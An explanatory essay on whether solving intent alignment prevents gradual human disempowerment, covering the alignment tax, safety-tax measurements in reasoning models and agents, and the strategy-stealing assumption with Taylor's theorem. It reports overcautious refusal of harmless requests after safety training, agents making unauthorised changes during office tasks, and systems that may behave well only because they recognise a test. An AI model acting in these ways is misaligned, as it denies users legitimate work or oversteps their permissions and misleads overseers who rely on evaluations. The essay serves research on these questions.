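# Competitiveness and Strategy-Stealing as Conditions for Solving Intent Alignment

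## Intent alignment, gradual disempowerment and the meaning of "solved"

An AI system is intent-aligned when it tries to do what the person or group directing it wants. Much technical work on AI safety aims for this because a very capable system with other aims could take control away from people. People could also lose control gradually, even if no AI ever rebelled. Firms, governments and media might hand over more of their work to AI because those that do outcompete those that keep humans in charge, until people have little say over any of them. Researchers disagree about whether intent alignment would prevent this. Those who think it would usually attach two conditions. Aligned AI must be almost as cheap and capable as unaligned AI, and people using it must be able to do whatever unaligned or less scrupulous rivals can do. The answer therefore depends largely on whether these conditions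 hold, and on whether "alignment is solved" already includes them.

### What the term covers

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose definition of intent alignment much of this debate uses, summarized it on the podcast AXRP (2021). A system is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do", and misaligned if it isn't. His stock example of misalignment is an AI that wants the far future to contain many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

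Intent alignment depends on what an AI is trying to do, and is separate from its competence. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best for an employer. If the assistant buys apples because they think the employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. The same is true of an assistant who misreads an instruction or misses a side effect, and of an AI that tries to build an aligned successor but accidentally builds an unaligned one. Better knowledge would make any of them more useful without making them more aligned.

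Intent alignment is also separate from having good values. An AI that faithfully helps a swindler is aligned with the swindler. Working out what is right is a different problem on this view, although an aligned AI could help someone who wanted to work on it.

Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise. There is no settled way to say what an AI system is "trying" to do, and its training objective is a poor guide. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people do not try to maximise it. "What the person wants" is even harder to define, because people want things that conflict, and an adviser can bring out different wants by choosing which consequences to mention. Some researchers also object to what the definition excludes. If alignment is only about motive, then helping people understand their own values, or protecting them from manipulation by other AIs, becomes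 a matter of competence, and readers may conclude that it is less urgent. Christiano replies that the narrow term is meant to let people discuss the problems separately and should not determine which has priority.

Two related terms recur in the debate. Single-single alignment is intent alignment between one AI system and one human principal (the person whose wishes the AI is meant to follow), leaving aside interactions between multiple such pairs. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction, including shutdown, by the people responsible for it.

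### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for the slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do today. Deliberate pressure, such as votes, strikes and boycotts, is part of the reason, but they argue that the larger part is that these institutions have needed people to function at all.

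People can buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because someone will pay for their work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Humans are therefore both the buyers and the sellers in most transactions, and production follows what they want without anyone having to arrange it.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs an educated workforce and a willing army has reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator depends on police who might refuse orders. Culture has also needed a human audience, because ideas spread through human minds. A doctrine that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them.

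Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to other ones. Kulveit and colleagues consider an AI that can substitute for human thinking almost everywhere, including in the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to. Such an AI would remove the need for human participation in the economy, the state and culture. Wages would no longer be people's main source of income, and demand would shift towards whoever, or whatever, holds the money. The state could draw its revenue from AI profits and staff its security forces with machines. AI systems could write, circulate and even consume much of the culture, so an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed its human followers.

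The argument holds that competition makes it hard for people to refuse to hand decisions over to AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will make slower and worse decisions about investment and supply than one that lets AI decide, and may go out of business. Its rival can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and is subject to wage rules and payroll taxes. Governments face a similar choice in defence and economic planning because they compete with other governments. Expectations can also speed up the process, because people who expect machines to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which makes the machines more necessary.

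Losses in one domain then weaken people in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, much as the tobacco industry did for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, this makes up for lost wages, but citizens lose economic leverage over the state because it no longer depends on their taxes, and the state gains leverage over them because they depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden.

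The paper distinguishes two end states. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that appears prosperous. Either can develop gradually while every AI system follows the goals it was given, so the paper argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

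This argument rests on incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. No society has ever run without human labour, so nobody has observed what happens when a society stops depending on it. The nearest real case in the paper is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil or similar income and is less accountable to its citizens because it needs less from them. But the rulers of these states keep power, as do the elites and soldiers whose loyalty they buy. The case is therefore much better evidence that most people could lose influence than that everyone could.

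### The dispute over whether alignment is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected soon after the paper appeared. He doubts this kind of failure is plausible if researchers solve single-single alignment "with minimal alignment tax". The alignment tax is the performance, money, time or options that users lose by choosing an aligned AI over the best unaligned alternative.

Greenblatt starts from the fact that humans now own the capital and run the institutions. If each of them has an AI that faithfully represents their interests, and it is cheap enough to do so constantly and in detail, they should on average keep their initial share of influence, at least if they save rather than spend. The argument does not require everyone to cooperate. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power, and they can ask an aligned AI whether a proposed arrangement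 would reduce it. If it would, they have a selfish reason to choose a different one.

Greenblatt claims only that some humans would remain in control, not that the result would be pleasant. He thinks that small groups might use AI to seize power, that wealth might become extremely unequal, and that very many people could die in conflicts along the way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people.

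David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and one of the paper's six authors, rejects the claim that alignment solves the problem. He adds that the problem would matter even if it did, because nobody is entitled to assume that alignment will succeed. He also asks what "solved" means. He takes Greenblatt to mean that anyone can trivially make an AI system intent-aligned, and he thinks trouble remains even then. Such a system might tell its owner that it can build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned successor will let the owner win. The owner, under pressure from rivals, agrees. This is consistent with Christiano's definition, since the AI was candid and did what its owner wanted. But after seven such gambles in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned is less than even, if the odds are independent.

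In a second reading, "solved" means that AI systems learn what people want well enough to keep correcting their behaviour towards it. Krueger models this as a cooperative game in which the AI has to infer a person's goals and help achieve them. No real system has the computing power to play this game perfectly, and he suspects that this limitation leaves a lot of room for serious error.

Krueger is most interested in the case he finds more realistic, in which alignment works imperfectly and developers can openly trade safety for performance. Developers would still face some of this tradeoff even if alignment were technically solved, because it takes resources to get assurance, meaning good evidence that a particular system is aligned. An AI may be perfectly aligned while its owners have no strong grounds for believing so. Krueger expects careful owners who do the work to find out to lose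 to those who decide that the system seems fine and release it.

Greenblatt and Krueger are partly answering different questions. Greenblatt's claim assumes that the tax is minimal, and most of what Krueger describes is a tax, such as a safer successor being less likely to win or a careful firm spending months on checks. If Greenblatt's assumption holds strictly, these examples don't apply. If it doesn't, his conclusion needs a further argument that people can bear the tax. He argues that they would bear it only once, whereas he takes Krueger to expect a tax that never ends.

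Some of the disagreement would remain even if the alignment tax were zero. Another of the paper's authors has said, while unsure, that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective problems in their principals' favour. The author's example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with its own very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or advise against a power-sharing deal too complicated for the weaker side to trust. The author is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

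The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than the paper. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he calls alignment "Phase 1". Humanity loses if it fails at this phase, but if it succeeds, it enters a second phase in which people must find a way to stay in control of systems that are better than them at nearly everything. He expects owners to let their AIs act on their own, because owners who keep supervising theirs will lose to those who don't. He thinks people could lose control this way even if the AIs understood their instructions and did not conspire with one another.

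How much "solving" alignment would achieve also depends on what "aligned" means. If it means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, the paper's defenders say their argument still holds. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, they accept that success would rule out disempowerment. That would be a far larger achievement than solving alignment as Christiano defines it. Kulveit and colleagues also apply "alignment" to economies and governments, using it to mean how far any system satisfies what humans want. Every AI could therefore be aligned in Christiano's sense while society is badly misaligned in theirs.

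### The two conditions

Without the differences of vocabulary, the optimistic position rests on two premises about the world in which aligned AI would operate.

1. Alignment imposes no meaningful cost. An actor who chooses an aligned AI gets something about as fast, cheap and capable as the best unaligned one, and can tell that it is aligned without falling behind.
2. Actors under human direction can do anything that unaligned or less scrupulous actors can do. This is close to what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, on which people can match any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain lasting influence.

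Together they require competitiveness, the degree to which actors using aligned AI can match rivals who use unaligned AI or accept fewer constraints. The conditions partly overlap. If an owner will not let an AI lie to customers, for example, the owner's aims create a disadvantage, and the rival also has a strategy that the owner lacks. Still, either condition can fail while the other holds.

Suppose two freight brokers each have half of a market. The first uses an aligned AI that checks with managers before committing the firm to anything, so customers wait an hour for a quote. The second uses an AI that answers in a minute, but nobody at the firm quite knows what goals it is pursuing. If customers don't mind the wait, the first firm keeps its half of the market, and its people still decide what to do with the profits. If customers do mind, the first firm loses orders every week. Its owners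 can let it shrink or switch to their rival's system, and in either case the aligned AI handles less of the trade.

Now suppose that the aligned AI becomes just as fast, so that the first condition holds. The second firm's AI, which has no household to support and is indifferent to the risk, starts a price war that will probably bankrupt both companies. The first firm's owners have mortgages, so they tell their own AI to give up the contested routes, and it does exactly as they ask.

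## What alignment costs, and how the cost is measured

The hour that the freight broker's customers wait for a quote is an alignment tax, because the owners could end the wait tomorrow by switching to an AI they understand less well. The competitiveness condition holds only if all forms of this tax add up to almost nothing, and researchers have measured only some of them.

### Where the idea comes from

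In an early estimate, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) measured the cost of alignment in development time. It compared two projects with the same ideas and computing power, both building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One project hurries but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, it would need at least three years if the reckless project needed two, and at least twelve if the reckless project needed ten.

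Support for this comes from other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of designing a rocket goes to keeping it from exploding. These comparisons make it unlikely that alignment will be free, but they don't give a figure for its cost. NASA's multiple is far above the 50% that Yudkowsky settled on.

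The usual reference for "alignment tax" is a 2019 talk, published in writing as Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, since the aligned one is just as good. If it is so high that an aligned system would be useless or take forever to build, people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, the tax is probably somewhere between these extremes.

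Christiano described two responses, paying the tax and reducing it. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, suggests persuading individual developers to pay the tax or helping groups of them pay it together. To reduce the tax, researchers could advance the kinds of AI that look easiest to align, such as systems whose beliefs people can read directly. Or they could start from the methods that developers already use and look for aligned versions that work about as well.

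The alignment tax only has to be low enough for developers to accept, so greater willingness to accept it can make up for less technical progress. Greenblatt's assumption of a "minimal" tax is stricter because his argument is meant to work for selfish actors who have made no agreement with one another, and such actors will accept only a small tax.

### Kinds of cost

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways an aligned system can fall behind, because a delay can be anything from harmless to fatal depending on the contest. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready at about the same time.

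Kokotajlo illustrates the difference with three imagined futures. In the first, an AI that reaches a certain level of ability improves so quickly that whoever gets there first controls what happens next. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but arrives 100 days late, loses everything. In the second, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, with nobody in overall control. A 100-day delay hardly matters there, but a small difference in price or quality has decades to take effect. In the third, a few powerful factions manoeuvre against one another for almost ten years, and the quality of each side's AI advisers matters much more than their price.

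Alignment methods also differ in which of these costs they impose. Kokotajlo guessed that training a leading system to have human values would take a long time to get right but add little to its running costs. He thought designing a system to avoid large effects on the world would be cheap and fairly quick, but would severely limit a system that advises a world leader, since such advice is supposed to have large effects. Kokotajlo calls these judgements "hot takes", and they are best read as examples of how a method can have a high cost in one category and a low cost in another.

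Costs also differ in how long they last. A one-off cost sets a developer back once, while a recurring cost keeps lowering its growth for as long as competition lasts. Greenblatt gave an example of a one-off cost in his exchange with Krueger. Two AI companies race for a prize that only one can win, and one of them cares about keeping people in charge. That company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it stops for a month to work on alignment. It still finishes first if it was more than a month ahead, which has a probability of one in three. If the month's work has an even chance of succeeding, the company wins with an aligned AI one time in six, compared with winning half the time if there were no alignment problem to solve.

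That is a large loss, but it happens once. A safeguard that checks every action an AI takes adds a cost each time the AI acts, and these recurring costs can compound. If each new model needs its own alignment work, a cost that looks one-off for a single model also recurs with every generation. Greenblatt's view that the tax ends therefore depends on aligned AIs helping to keep their successors aligned.

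In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also distinguished two parts of the alignment tax, a technique cost and a value cost. The technique cost comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at a given aim. For instance, training an AI to win clicks may be easier than training it to do good, because clicks are easy to count. The value cost comes from the aims themselves. A ban on deceiving customers loses some sales even if training the AI to obey it takes no extra effort. Better alignment research can shrink the technique cost but can't remove the value cost, because an AI that deceived customers anyway would no longer be doing what its owner wants.

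Carlsmith thinks this is the cleanest way to explain why people still worry about gradual disempowerment even when they assume alignment is solved. Greenblatt's "minimal alignment tax" is most naturally read as a claim about technique costs. The freight owners who gave up their routes in the price war incurred a value cost. It is harder to say whether some good values are always at a disadvantage, and the answer depends on what a contest rewards.

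Even if training is free and the owner's aims are ruthless, a cost remains because a careful owner still needs the assurance that Krueger described. Yudkowsky's list of extra work suggests what collecting evidence for that assurance involves. Developers would build tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning and train a separate AI, on different data, to look for problems in the first. Before the AI acted, they would question it at length about what it expected to happen. If something odd occurred, they would stop to find out why, while a hastier team would try patches until the system seemed to run again. A developer who skips all this may release an equally good system months earlier.

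Human review is the most familiar kind of assurance, and it slows a process by a larger factor as AI gets faster. If an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a manager takes ten more to check it, review doubles the time. If the next AI needs only one minute, review makes the process eleven times as long. In general, review makes the process 1 + *h*/*a* times as long, where *a* is the AI's time and *h* is the reviewer's, and this multiple grows without limit as *a* shrinks. Hiring more managers lets a firm check more decisions but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them. The firm could instead check a sample or have a second AI do the checking, but it would then need evidence that the sample or the second AI will catch the problems that matter.

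### Early measurements

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic made one of the first measurements in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their main intervention was a mild one. Before each new request, they placed example conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. They compared models of several sizes with and without the examples. The benefits grew with model size, and large models performed about as well on other tests as they did without the examples.

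*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, did report a tax. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which continues a piece of text whether or not the continuation is what a user wants, and trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training greatly reduced these drops.

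For the largest model, alignment added less than 2% to the computing used in GPT-3's original training. The RLHF stage used 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640 for the original training. These figures leave out the wages of the people who wrote and ranked answers.

Anthropic reported in 2022 that similar training made large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, builds on that finding to argue that some alignment methods make AI better at its work, and that competition would then spread them. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading developer adopted, including some with little apparent interest in alignment, because people found the trained models more useful.

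One reader of the essay objected that people who rate answers reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the gain in usefulness may come entirely from the helpfulness. A model whose raters ignored harm might be even more useful. Another reader pointed out that if a company knows a cheaper way to improve its product, spending the money on alignment is still a cost. A third argued that alignment work could make AI more useful on average and still leave the shortest path to a safe, very advanced AI longer than the shortest path to a dangerous one. The writers accepted this last point but maintained that methods that improve both alignment and usefulness are worth looking for.

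The objections are right about the definition. The alignment tax is the gap between an aligned system and the best unaligned one, and developers of both can use RLHF. Once every developer has a method that improves AI in general, the tax comes only from what careful developers do in addition to it.

### Reasoning models

Many recent papers study reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, and call the cost a "safety tax". The basic definition is a subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives it as

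Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

where θ_pre and θ_safe are a model's parameters before and after safety training, D is a set of test questions on general ability, and Φ is the model's score on them. A positive result is a loss.

Safety training in these papers usually means teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, which is only loosely related to intent alignment. A refusal may carry out the developer's wishes, but it goes against the user's. The results are still relevant to technique costs because they show how training that changes a model's behavior affects its other abilities.

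Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that training a reasoning model to refuse harmful questions can greatly reduce its accuracy. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the answers. One dataset put a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and the other put a long one. Before this training, the model averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science, and it answered 60.4% of harmful test questions harmfully. Training with the short reasoning cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also cut average accuracy to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. Training with the long reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%. Either kind of training took 15 minutes or less on eight processors, so even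 a small amount of computation led to a large loss in performance.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work suggests that much of the loss came from the data, and that learning to refuse does less damage than learning to imitate someone else's style. Developers usually take their examples of safe reasoning from another model or from people. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes rewriting these examples to resemble what the model being trained would produce itself. This raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the same short refusals, and models lost more ability the further the examples were from their own style.

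Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the conflict from the training process itself. Each training step changes a model's parameters in some direction. One direction improves safety and another improves reasoning, and if they point partly against each other, a step towards safety undoes some reasoning ability. For small steps, the loss is proportional to the size of the conflict, which the inner product of the two directions measures. The method deletes the part of the safety step that opposes reasoning and keeps the rest:

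g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

Here g_s is the safety step, g_r is the reasoning step and g̃_s is the corrected safety step. If g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), their inner product is −1 and the correction gives (0, 2). The model still moves 2 units in the direction that doesn't affect reasoning, but it no longer moves backwards in the direction that does.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. A 14-billion-parameter model's ability score rose by half a point. A 671-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

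Safety training made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. On benchmarks of such requests, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22.3%, but made the model slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. Sun and colleagues define the tax as a loss of reasoning performance, so they can report that they effectively eliminated it even though the model still refuses more than one in five of these borderline requests. Those refusals would matter to a business whose customers often make such requests.

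Surveys of the field have reached different conclusions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and notes that the remedies proposed by then still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The newer experiments fit this advice better, because the measured change in reasoning ability has ranged from a 31-point loss to a gain, depending on the data and the training method.

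Developers may also reduce the alignment tax by starting alignment during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic documents that encourage aligned behaviour to a model's pretraining data, which had only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper also counts difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, since developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing process, and adding documents requires no new algorithm.

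### Agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software. Their failures are often closer to failures of intent alignment, because an agent can delete or expose things its own user cares about.

How much ability an agent seems to lose from safety training depends heavily on the test. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on AgentAlign, a dataset of 18,749 examples that combines refusals of harmful tasks with ordinary use of tools. The AgentAlign paper had reported little loss, but on fairly easy tasks. On tasks that need several correct actions in sequence, the model's success rate fell from 64% to 17%. On a simpler test of tool use, it fell from 86% to 65%. The training raised the model's rate of safe behaviour on one benchmark from 44% to 91%, but the model had learned to avoid using its tools, which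 by itself reduces the harm it can do.

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, varied the kind of safety training given to an agent that operates a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Some training examples showed ordinary tasks. Others added a hazard, such as a fake website, and showed how to avoid it and still finish the task. A small third group showed refusals when the goal was harmful or couldn't be reached safely. They trained on each mixture for the same number of steps.

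| Training examples | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Safety training that taught the agent to work around hazards also made it better at ordinary tasks. Extra refusals lowered its task completion by about five points without making it safer.

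The agent trained on the full mixture appears to lose nothing in task completion compared with an agent trained only on ordinary tasks. But its completion rate is 3.5 points lower than that of the agent trained on ordinary tasks and hazards without refusals. A rival who didn't mind the extra risk would choose that agent, so 3.5 points is the better estimate of the alignment tax. The safety figures may overstate how well the agents resist attacks, because the benchmark counts an attack as avoided even if the agent simply failed at the task.

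Some training improves both security and usefulness. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) trained an agent on corrected versions of its own failures, filtered for both qualities. On email tasks in a benchmark that tests agents under attack, the attacks' success rate fell from 84% to 56%, while the agent's rose from 12% to 38%. The pattern was the same in four other task categories. But the agent started out bad at both, so it had more room to improve on both than a well-trained agent would.

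All of these costs come from training. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) reports one that recurs whenever the agent works. Its safeguard monitors the model for signs of danger during a task and steers it away from unsafe actions. In the test, agents built on three different models repeated harmless tasks they had already completed without the safeguard. With it, they completed 93.4% on average, a loss of 6.6 percentage points. The true cost may be smaller. If an agent's results vary between attempts, it will fail some tasks the second time by chance, and the test could not count tasks that the agent would complete only with the safeguard on.

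Measuring only task completion can also make careless agents look better than they are. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 models, each attempting 201 office-style tasks, reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs. In 11.4% of all runs, they reached the goal but also made an unauthorised change. Ambiguous instructions account for part of this, but even on clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. A test that checks only whether the agent reached the goal would count all of these runs as successes. An agent that stopped to ask for permission would score lower, which would look like an alignment tax, although the user might well prefer that agent.

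### Stronger systems and real opponents

Every measurement so far relies on a person or tool that can tell good results from bad ones. Mathematics tests have answer keys, and Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to grade their models' safety during training. When a system is more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to tell whether its answer to a hard problem is correct. They may also be unable to tell whether it behaves well because it is aligned or because it has recognised a test. If they can't judge performance or identify the aligned system, they can't measure how much worse it performs than an unaligned one.

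The current methods with the lowest alignment tax also depend on people knowing what good behaviour looks like. Kang and colleagues could show their agent how to get past a fake website because they knew the website was fake. Anthropic's finding that the tax was smaller for larger models is some reason for optimism, but people could still judge those models' answers fairly easily, so it is weak evidence about the tax for a system whose work nobody can check.

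Benchmarks can show that a model lost a point of accuracy, but not how much the loss matters, which depends on what rivals do. A firm with loyal customers may lose nothing, while one whose customers always choose the best product may lose a great deal. Benchmarks are especially likely to miss the disadvantage of a model that won't lie, make threats or take gambles its owner would refuse, because few tests reward those actions.

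## The strategy-stealing assumption and the theorem behind it

The strategy-stealing assumption, the second condition in the optimistic case, holds that a group of humans can gain about as much influence over the distant future as an unaligned AI of about the same size can. The name comes from a proof about board games, but the mathematical support comes from a theorem about how players divide a fixed prize.

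### Stealing a strategy in a board game

John Nash devised the board-game argument in the 1940s for Hex, in which two players take turns claiming cells and one of them must win. The argument is easiest to follow in noughts and crosses. Suppose the player who moves second had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere and then pretend it wasn't there. After the second player's reply, she would see one enemy mark on an otherwise empty board, which is the position the winning strategy was made for, so she could follow it. If the strategy ever required the square she was ignoring, she would already hold it and could put a cross anywhere else. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

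The argument assumes that the game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same moves with the same results, and that an extra move never hurts. Chess violates the second assumption because in some positions every available move worsens the player's position. Modern Go violates the first because the second player gets compensation points.

The proof also doesn't show the first player how to play. She knows her opponent can't force a win, but she may have no practical way to find her own best moves. Greg Bodwin and Ofer Grossman proved in 2019 that finding a winning strategy is PSPACE-hard in two families of such games, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

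The AI version shares little with this argument except the name. It involves many actors who move at once and divide something between them, and the question is how large a share a big group can secure. People competing with an unaligned AI would copy a real strategy to keep up, while the strategy stolen in noughts and crosses is imagined only to prove that it can't exist.

### Taylor's theorem

Researchers need a common measure of success to compare AIs with different goals. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, an early post by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, takes one from Christiano. Agents with very different final goals need many of the same resources, such as money, energy and computing power, so one can compare the agents by how well they acquire these. Taylor wanted to know whether AIs working for people could compete on this measure even if they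 had poor beliefs about the world.

She modelled the contest as a unit-sum game, in which the players' shares always add up to one. Each of *n* players chooses an action from the same set, and some unknown fact *X* about the world also affects the result. Player *i* then receives a share *s*ᵢ, where

*s*ᵢ(*X*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ≥ 0 and *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1.

The game is symmetric if a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who does it, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over the combined actions of its members, so they can randomise and coordinate their choices.

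Taylor's main theorem concerns a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. Given everyone else's policies, the coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *X* is.

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as one rival group with *m* members. They are at most 1/*k* of the players, so the coalition has at least (*k* − 1)*m* members.
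2. Divide the coalition into *k* − 1 groups of *m* players each. Any players left over may do anything.
3. Have each group choose its actions at random from the rivals' own policy, independently of the rivals and of the other groups.
4. There are now *k* groups of equal size, including the rivals, and all of them choose in the same way. By symmetry, they all have the same expected share.
5. Since all shares add up to one, each group expects at most 1/*k*. The rivals therefore get at most 1/*k*, and the coalition gets the rest.

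Suppose 99 players face a single rival, so that *k* is 100 and each group has one member. The rival prospects for metal with a probability of 70% and trades with a probability of 30%. Each of the 99 chooses independently with the same odds. They don't need to know whether there is any metal. If there is, prospectors do well, but all 100 players were equally likely to become prospectors. Each player therefore expects 1% of the total, and the 99 together expect 99%.

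That is an average, and the actual outcome can be all or nothing. If one player drawn at random wins the whole prize, the 99 still have an expected share of 99%, but they have a 1% chance of getting nothing.

The theorem gives the coalition a minimum, but it can do much better in some games. Taylor describes one in which everyone picks a number and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. With 100 players and 1,000 numbers, if 51 players secretly agree on a random number, the other 49 can only guess it, and their combined expected share is less than 0.1%. Because such games exist, no general strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share, so the theorem doesn't help people who already hold less than half of the relevant resources.

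The number game also depends on the majority keeping its number secret, and Taylor points out that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her main theorem avoids this problem, because each copying group needs to coordinate only as many people as the rivals do, and it doesn't matter if the rivals know what the groups are doing.

### Why the theorem promises no more

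The guarantee rises in steps. For example, a coalition with 60% of the players falls between the thresholds for *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the total. A five-player game proves that no better theorem is possible. The LessWrong user cousin_it proposed the game as a simpler version of another contributor's example.

Each of five players chooses red or blue. Those who choose the rarer colour win, each loser pays 1, and the winners split the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. Two of the players form a pair and choose different colours, and the other three form a coalition against them. The three can either all choose the same colour or split two to one.

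| Choices of the three | Pair's total | Three's total | Three's share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same colour | +3 | −3 | 0% |
| Two of one colour, one of the other | +0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |

If the three all choose blue, there are four blues and one red. The red player is one of the pair and collects 4, while their partner pays 1. If the three split, there are three players of one colour and two of the other. The two winners get 1.5 each. One of them belongs to the pair, and their partner again pays 1. As a group, the three lose either way, even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

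Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by 5 turns these payments into shares of a fixed total. The three make up 60% of the players but then get at most 50% of the total, which is the minimum that the theorem guarantees.

Two of the coalition's three members can copy the pair and do as well as it does, but the third has nobody to match with and loses 1. The two have no selfish reason to share their winnings with the third, so a coalition that is supposed to protect all its members could easily break up.

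Adding colours makes the gap larger. With 34 colours and 101 players, a minority of 34 can choose one colour each and hold the other 67 to exactly half. If one more player joins the majority, the majority can form two full groups of 34, and the theorem guarantees it two thirds. These jumps matter much less for large majorities, because a coalition with more than 90% of the players is always guaranteed a share within one percentage point of its size. The colour game should therefore worry people who expect a narrow majority of powerful AI systems to be aligned, but it hardly affects the case of 99 against 1.

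### What the theorem takes for granted

The 99 players keep their 99% because the game has four properties. The first is symmetry, meaning that they can take the same actions as the rival and get the same results. Laws, moral scruples or a need for breathable air could break this symmetry by ruling out some actions for people but not for an AI.

The proof also requires the total to be fixed, because its last step calculates the coalition's share as one minus the rival's. If the players can destroy part of the prize by fighting over it, holding the rival to a small share no longer ensures that the coalition gets a large one.

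The coalition must also know the rival's policy early enough to act on it. It doesn't have to see each move, since it copies how the rival chooses and then makes its own random choices. But it can't copy a rival who hides its plans or its existence.

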